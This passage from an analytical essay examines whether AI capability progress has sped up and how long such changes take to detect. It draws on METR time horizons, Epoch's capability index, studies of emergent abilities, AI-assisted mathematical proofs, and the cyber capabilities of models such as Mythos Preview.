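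Each record is also an uncertain measurement. Suppose the time horizon's doubling time falls from seven months to four, and one new record arrives each quarter. If every measurement is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.5, which has a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes, a CUSUM with a threshold of 4 takes about a year to raise an alarm. With the much wider interval for Opus 4.6, it takes a year and a half. These delays are somewhat pessimistic because part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and since all the models attempt the same tasks, some of that error cancels when they are compared. But METR's intervals leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, which would widen them by another 14%, according to ErnestScribbler.

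Evaluation adds delay. METR warns that it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release, or skip the model, because its capacity is limited. If a skipped model would have been the first to show a faster trend, the analyst has to wait for the next model that METR measures.

Detection takes even longer when models can already solve most of the hardest tasks in a test. Suppose the hardest part of a test consists of 20 tasks that each take a human 16 hours, and success follows METR's curve with a slope, b, of 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 10 of the tasks. This rises to about 13 at a 32-hour horizon, 15 at 64 hours, 17 at 128 hours and 18 at 256 hours. Luck can easily change the result by two tasks, so the test can barely distinguish a 64-hour horizon from a 128-hour one. If progress sped up in this range, the scores might show very little of it.

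METR was already close to this limit when it released Time Horizon 1.1. It had increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but it acknowledged that the latest models still failed relatively few tasks. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and Cotra reported in March that it had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She thought her colleagues at METR might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure AI agents' true time horizons through the end of the year.

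Longer tasks take more time to prepare because someone has to establish how long a human needs to complete them. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Changing the tasks can also create an apparent break. When METR switched to the new suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, and their confidence intervals overlap. An analyst who combined old-suite estimates for early models with new-suite estimates for recent ones could mistake part of the difference between the suites for faster progress.

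The remedy is to retest the older models on the new tasks, but this is not always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and partly because the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the testing software.

Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that depend on judgement, which computers can't easily mark. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but while every model fails them, the scores can't show whether progress is speeding up. Having people judge the results is also slower than automatic marking.

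Even after an acceleration is widely apparent, its size can remain unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) describes a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors). According to the post, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, but after a year of data, the interval for that speed-up still ran from about 1.3 to 3 times.

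## Has the overall pace of AI progress changed abruptly before?

Analysts have reported two changes of pace since 2023. The first came in 2024, and public data support it well. The second began in late 2025. There is good evidence for it at one company, Anthropic, but most of that evidence is secret. Public scores for the industry as a whole show a smaller change or none.

### The speed-up of 2024

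In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which has the model try many problems and strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

Both of the main measures of capability began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October. The first reasoning models came out between those two dates.

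Nobody could have observed the change on these measures as it happened, because neither measure existed yet. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, estimating that it had doubled every seven months since 2019 and noting that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Epoch uses GPT-5 to set the scale of the ECI, so the index in its present form can't predate GPT-5's release in August 2025. The data behind the 90% estimate include a model from mid-December 2025, at least 20 months after the change.

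Estimates of the size of the acceleration also depend on the period measured. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons doubled every four months across 2024 and 2025, and every three months in 2025 alone. Compared with a doubling time of seven months, those are accelerations of 75% and 133%, far above Epoch's 40%.

### A contest between eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more thoroughly, two years after its apparent start. A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged each curve on results not used to fit it. For the ECI, Epoch fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the later results one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch decided beforehand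 to rank the curves mainly by their error over the next six months.

| Curve | Formula (t is time in years) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a date chosen by software | At most one change of slope |
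| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The pace rises without limit as a certain date approaches |

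Epoch applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. There was strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except the WeirdML index. The reasoning split made the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

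These conclusions held when Epoch prepared the data in four different ways. One of them guards against mistaking more frequent model releases for faster progress.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has the clearest signal to learn from. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that computers can't easily check.

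The test has two weaknesses as a guide to what forecasters could have known. Epoch chose the curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had done well, whereas a forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to draw a separate line for them. Also, none of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison could detect an acceleration but could not properly test whether progress was about to stall.

### Some of the gains came before reasoning models

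Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI. Scores also jumped when o1-mini appeared. It scored 137, while the June 2024 record would have reached about 131 by then if it had kept rising at 6 points a year.

However, the same table suggests that the pace picked up earlier. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the next eight months, models without reasoning gained 7.8 points, or 12 points a year. This is close to the later pace of the reasoning models and fits a break in April better than one in September. The estimate is rough, because GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. The flat year may also only mean that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead for its time.

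Epoch AI acknowledges that "reasoning" is a loose label. Within a few months, developers began using more computing power to answer questions, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning. Because these changes came so close together, their timing alone can't show how much each contributed to any change in the pace of progress.

### A prediction that progress would level off

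In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani interpreted METR's data differently in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They accepted that recent gains were large but doubted that the pace would last. New technologies often improve fastest soon after their introduction, and developers had been training models to reason for little more than a year. The fast progress of 2025 might therefore consist of early gains that developers could not repeat.

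Ge and colleagues' simplest model is a single S-shaped curve fitted to the time horizons of 15 record-setting AI models. Growth is fastest at the curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, and slows after that. The curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison isn't fair. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Ge and colleagues also tested their curve on the data they had used to fit it, and they acknowledge both problems.

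A second model separates a system's basic ability from its reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow their own S-curve, and the γs are constants. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential while new curves keep taking off, but levels off after the last one. On this view, METR's straight line depends on breakthroughs continuing to arrive. In the model, the inflection point is in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

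The single S-curve, with its inflection point in June 2025, has already failed. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the time horizon could at most double after that date. GPT-5's horizon two months later was 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about four and a half hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Part of that gap comes from METR's new set of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% too gives about seven hours, which is within the wide interval for Opus 4.6 but well below its 12-hour estimate.

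The ECI provides a second check. The highest score rose 15 points, from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so this rise equals three doublings in a year, while the S-curve allowed at most one.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast diverged from METR's only in July 2026. No model in Epoch AI's table had beaten the June record by early August, but an earlier record had also stood for three and a half months in early 2025. Later evidence suggests that progress has not plateaued. The newest models in the studies below still improve on earlier ones, and in November Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. A few months is too short to reject the broader idea that progress would slow without new breakthroughs.

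### A second speed-up, at Anthropic

Suspicion that the pace had changed again grew after Anthropic presented its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to the wiki page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. These benchmarks are only weakly linked to Epoch's public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public scores.

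*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up depended on the date chosen for the break in the trend. With a break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but this estimate rests on only two months of progress. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken six months at the old pace. In April, nobody could tell whether the gain was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

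In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

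METR published its own findings on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny, METR studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Its main estimate is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

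That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. When METR varied its methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which is barely a change, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

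Outsiders can't check most of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. The redacted evidence may not be decisive either, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves weight because its staff saw far more than anyone else outside the company, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

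Accounts differ even on the baseline period. Bot Mutiny gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the latest year with the year before. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

### What unreleased models add

METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including the unreleased models makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the slope had not otherwise changed, though one could still argue this from the public models alone.

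A mixture of a jump and a faster pace also remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. A large jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal data points represent alternative versions of models that Anthropic released. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If so, the internal data contain fewer independent observations than they seem to.

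Public data can lag a gain in capabilities by roughly two months, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's index put the model at about 161 in early April 2026, but Epoch AI's public table has no score for it. The best Claude model in that table was then Opus 4.6, at 155, and no Claude model reached a similar level there until Claude Fable 5 scored 162 on 9 June. The comparison is rough because the scales aren't identical, although Opus 4.6's scores on the two were within about two points of each other.

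### Did the whole industry speed up again?

The table below uses only the best of Epoch's public scores at the start and end of each period. All four rows start with Claude 3 Opus, the leading model in February 2024, and end with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Best public model from | Dividing date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer | August 2025 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
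| Any developer | October 2025 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's speed-up is about the same whichever date divides the periods, but moving the date by two months turns the industry's modest acceleration into a slight slowdown. Epoch AI likewise describes frontier progress since September 2024 as linear. These scores stop in the summer of 2026 and leave out unreleased models, so they can't rule out a more recent change.

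The pattern fits an objection from nostalgebraist (2024), who discussed METR's report when it appeared in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. nostalgebraist argues that the industry's trend sped up in 2024 because OpenAI sped up and moved ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. If the whole industry had sped up both times, it would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. Anthropic may simply have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

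Company revenues show a related effect. The essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total had risen. A combined series can therefore change pace even when no company in it does, and it can also obscure a change at a single company.

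Google DeepMind's experience also counts against a general speed-up. In October 2026, the company reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's help only kept the pace steady as further gains became harder.

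### Is AI speeding up its own development?

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from AI doing research work, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. METR calls this judgement very uncertain, and its reasons are redacted.

Cotra works out how much help AI would have to give. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their work has a limited effect. Cotra assumes, for simplicity:

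rate of efficiency gains ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Under this assumption, doubling or tripling the rate requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the equation is a convenient simplification, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

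The explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, its progress should follow a new straight line. If Mythos was a one-off jump, the slope should fall back towards its old value. If AI is speeding up research, and better models speed it up more, the slope should keep rising unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds it back. One year of data is too little to tell whether the slope changed once or is still changing.

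### A break in skill at running experiments

The public benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, a skill that matters for this question. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight tasks, with each attempt limited to 40 hours on one advanced chip. The model under test proposes each experiment, and a separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts do the same job and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

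Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3. They searched for a break in the trend and found one on 11 December 2025, the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (p < 0.001). The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and has doubled every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months).

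The final scores from the same runs show no significant break (p = 0.12). They doubled relative to the expert's score every 14.6 months throughout. This doesn't prove that the pace stayed the same, because a modest change could easily go undetected with so few models. But the contrast is large, and it may come from diminishing returns over the course of a run. Suppose the expert's score rises by only 5% in the last 20 of the 40 hours. A model that does 5% better throughout will match the expert's final score in about half the time. A small gain in quality near the expert's level can therefore double the multiplier.

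Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the multiplier against the ECI instead of time. It doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Together with the doubling times, these figures imply that the tested models gained about 13 ECI points a year before December 2025 and 18 afterwards. After the break, general capability grew about 1.4 times as fast as before, which matches METR's estimate for all developers, while the compute multiplier grew nearly five times as fast. Most of the break must therefore come from something more specific than general progress.

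The tasks are easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. They also labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found that none contained a component new to the research literature. The models had become much more efficient at adjusting and combining known methods. That could speed up a great deal of research, but it is unclear whether the models can supply the new ideas that longer-term progress may depend on.

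### How long recognition took

| | 2024 speed-up | Speed-up from late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated start | April to October 2024 | October to December 2025 |
| First suspicion | March 2025, after 5 to 11 months | April 2026, after 4 to 6 months |
| Solid evidence | December 2025 to April 2026, after 14 to 24 months | November 2026 for Anthropic, after 11 to 13 months; none yet for the whole industry |

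Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months in their simulations, where new results were plentiful and available immediately. Analysts took between 11 months and two years to gather solid evidence of real changes. They had the ECI and the time horizon from the start of the second episode, which probably helped them suspect that change sooner.

Few analysts now dispute that AI capabilities on well-defined tasks have advanced faster since 2024 than before, or that progress in Anthropic's models sped up again in late 2025. They disagree about when each change began, how large it was and what caused it. Their estimates of size differ enough to matter for planning, since a further gain of 30 ECI points would take two years at 15 points a year but only about a year at the pace METR measured at Anthropic.

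## Can one ability jump while the overall trend stays smooth?

An index such as the ECI combines many abilities, so one of them can improve suddenly while the index stays on trend. Dangerous capabilities are usually specific, such as breaking into computer networks, so a forecaster could predict the index correctly and still miss a sudden improvement in one of them.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose an AI model must complete 50 steps in a row, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.5% to 61%.

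The table shows an invented series of models whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Reliability per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | Average of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 33% | 0.001% | 16% |
| 1 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 95% | 77% | 8% | 43% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 88% | 28% | 58% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 94% | 53% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 97% | 73% | 85% |

The average rises by 11 to 16 points every year, which looks like steady progress, while the chance of completing the 50-step task goes from almost zero to more than half in three years. Someone who tested only that task would have had little warning. On a test with 100 such tasks, the year 1 model would score zero about 60% of the time.

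Real mistakes are not independent, and a model can sometimes notice and correct its own. This can make the change more abrupt. If a model that gets each step right 90% of the time learns to correct half of its errors, its success rate on the 50-step task jumps from 0.5% to 8%.

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

In the example, the underlying skill improves gradually. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that skills themselves arrive suddenly. The quantisation model tries to explain why a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data.

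The theory makes three assumptions. A model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", and the model has either learned a given skill or not. It learns the most useful skills first. Finally, the share of examples that need the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), so a few skills are needed very often and most are needed rarely.

Suppose that learning a skill cuts the loss from b to a on the examples that need it. After the model has learned n skills, only examples that need a rarer skill still have the higher loss. Adding up their shares gives:

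average loss ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

This is a smooth power law, even though each skill arrived in a single step. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of skills reduces the loss above a by about 24%.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small neural networks on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd or even number. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The 100th most common subtask made up about 0.05% of the examples, so learning it barely affected the average.

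The evidence from real language models is weaker. For some words, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most words depend on several skills at once, but ordinary gradual learning would produce much the same pattern. They also built the artificial task to satisfy their assumptions. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a sudden gain on a task can't show whether the model has learned one reusable skill or parts of several.

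A sudden gain in the score may also follow a gradual change inside the model. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly learned useful internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

Averages are easier to predict than individual skills in practice too. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a predictable relationship between loss and the average score across many tasks, but left predicting individual tasks to future work. An index also leaves out any ability that nobody has thought to test. For example, a 2016 table of important AI capabilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which Erdil reproduces, did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

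### The debate over emergent abilities

In 2022, researchers began to argue about whether language models gain abilities without warning as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

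"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, with no major change in design.

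Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring method might exaggerate these jumps, because a test that accepts only a perfect answer gives no credit for getting closer to it. On six of the tasks, the loss had been improving while the scores were still near chance, but they could not tell from this when the scores would rise.

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps come mainly from the scoring method. Their reasoning is the same as in the 50-step example, with the digits of an answer in place of steps. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability of about p^L, so a smooth improvement in p looks like a sudden gain in accuracy.

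Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models' accuracy was above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which does give partial credit, the jumps they had chosen to test disappeared.

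Later work found jumps that remained under smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score. For abilities like this, a forecaster may be able to predict only the chance that a given training run will succeed.

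The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Their formula divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10, or 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

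### Predicting scores from smaller models

A developer can estimate what a large model will do before training it if small models' scores contain enough information. Results so far are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

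Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), all at Apple, had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted accuracy, Q, on 12 benchmarks directly from the computing power used in training, C:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here A and α are constants estimated separately for each benchmark. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit the curve, the average error was 2 percentage points. But the curve can't predict when a model will first gain an ability, which is the harder problem, because it was fitted only to models that scored at least five points above chance.

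van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a benchmark easier by giving models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of its words hidden. Small models that normally score near zero then get some answers right. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

accuracy = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × hint + β₃)

The βs are constants, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses for the ECI. The researchers fit the curve to small models' results at many hint levels, then set the hint level to zero to predict how a larger model will do without help.

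One test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ operations would score on school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the prediction was within 3 points of that. A standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several groups of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is good evidence that some apparently sudden gains can be predicted from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. But the method needs either a worked solution or a stronger model to provide the hints, so it can't be applied directly to a problem that nobody has solved. It also assumes that developers train the large model in the same way as the small ones, so it doesn't cover a change like the arrival of reasoning models. The main results leave out groups in which every model scored zero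 without hints, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear.

Even a perfect method would not make the effects of a new ability gradual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an underlying score that rises steadily with scale, s, and a task that the model passes only when the score exceeds a threshold, τ:

score = a × log(s) + b; the model passes if score > τ

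Measuring the model's score instead of whether it passes makes it easier to estimate when it will reach the threshold. But people outside the laboratory may care only about whether it reaches the threshold. For example, an attacker who completes 45 of the 50 steps needed to break into a bank's computers gets nothing.

Small measurement errors also matter more near a threshold. In the 50-step example, a forecaster who expects 98% reliability per step will predict a 36% success rate. If the true reliability is 99%, the model will succeed 61% of the time.

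### Two famous problems in mathematics

A mathematical proof is an example of a threshold, because one unrepaired gap makes it incomplete. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

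On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians solved only one in the first 25 years, and then two more were solved within about three months.

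People contributed to some of these successes. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We also can't tell how often AI solves such problems without knowing how many others people tried and failed to solve with it.

When a computer can reliably check answers, a small increase in the chance of success per attempt can greatly increase the chance of solving a problem. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, it has a 22% chance of finding at least one correct proof. If the chance per attempt rises to 0.5%, the chance over 500 attempts rises to 92%. A laboratory could therefore go from probable failure to probable success by using better models, paying for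 more attempts, or both.

Neither overall index showed that these results were close. Epoch's public index had stayed on trend up to the summer. Anthropic's internal index had begun rising faster, but that doesn't show which problems a model will solve. The proofs also wouldn't have raised an index much, because its benchmarks mostly contain questions with known answers.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

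When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

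The benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Some of the changes look like the 50-step example. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which an AI agent must take over through a long chain of attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The jump would have been much smaller on the overall index. Mythos Preview scored only about two points higher on Anthropic's similar index than Epoch's public trend implied for April 2026. That gap equals less than two months of progress and is no larger than the differences between the two scales. The jump was clearer among Anthropic's own models, because Mythos Preview's 8-point gain over Opus 4.6 put it about four months ahead of the company's old trend.

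There had been some warning in cybersecurity. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that Opus 4.6 was already a marked advance when it came out in February.

The number of newly disclosed flaws then rose sharply. Epoch AI (2026) counted the flaws that 21 large software companies and projects rated high or critical. The monthly total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,550, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

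This surge is weaker evidence of a jump in ability than it seems. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security company AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

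Other users reported few false alarms, and this may have been the more important improvement. An engineer who can check 20 reports a week will confirm one flaw if one in 20 reports is correct, and ten if half are. Real-world results can therefore jump even if the model was already good at finding flaws.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, but that its advance in finding flaws is uncertain. Changes in reporting also make the disclosure counts noisy. For example, Epoch notes that Linux began assigning its own records in 2024 and then added thousands for old fixes. But this happened two years before the surge, so it can't explain the surge's timing.

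### How often did older technologies jump?

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 38 historical technology trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a speed record has been rising by 1 mph a year and then rises by 120 mph in the next year, the jump is worth 119 extra years.

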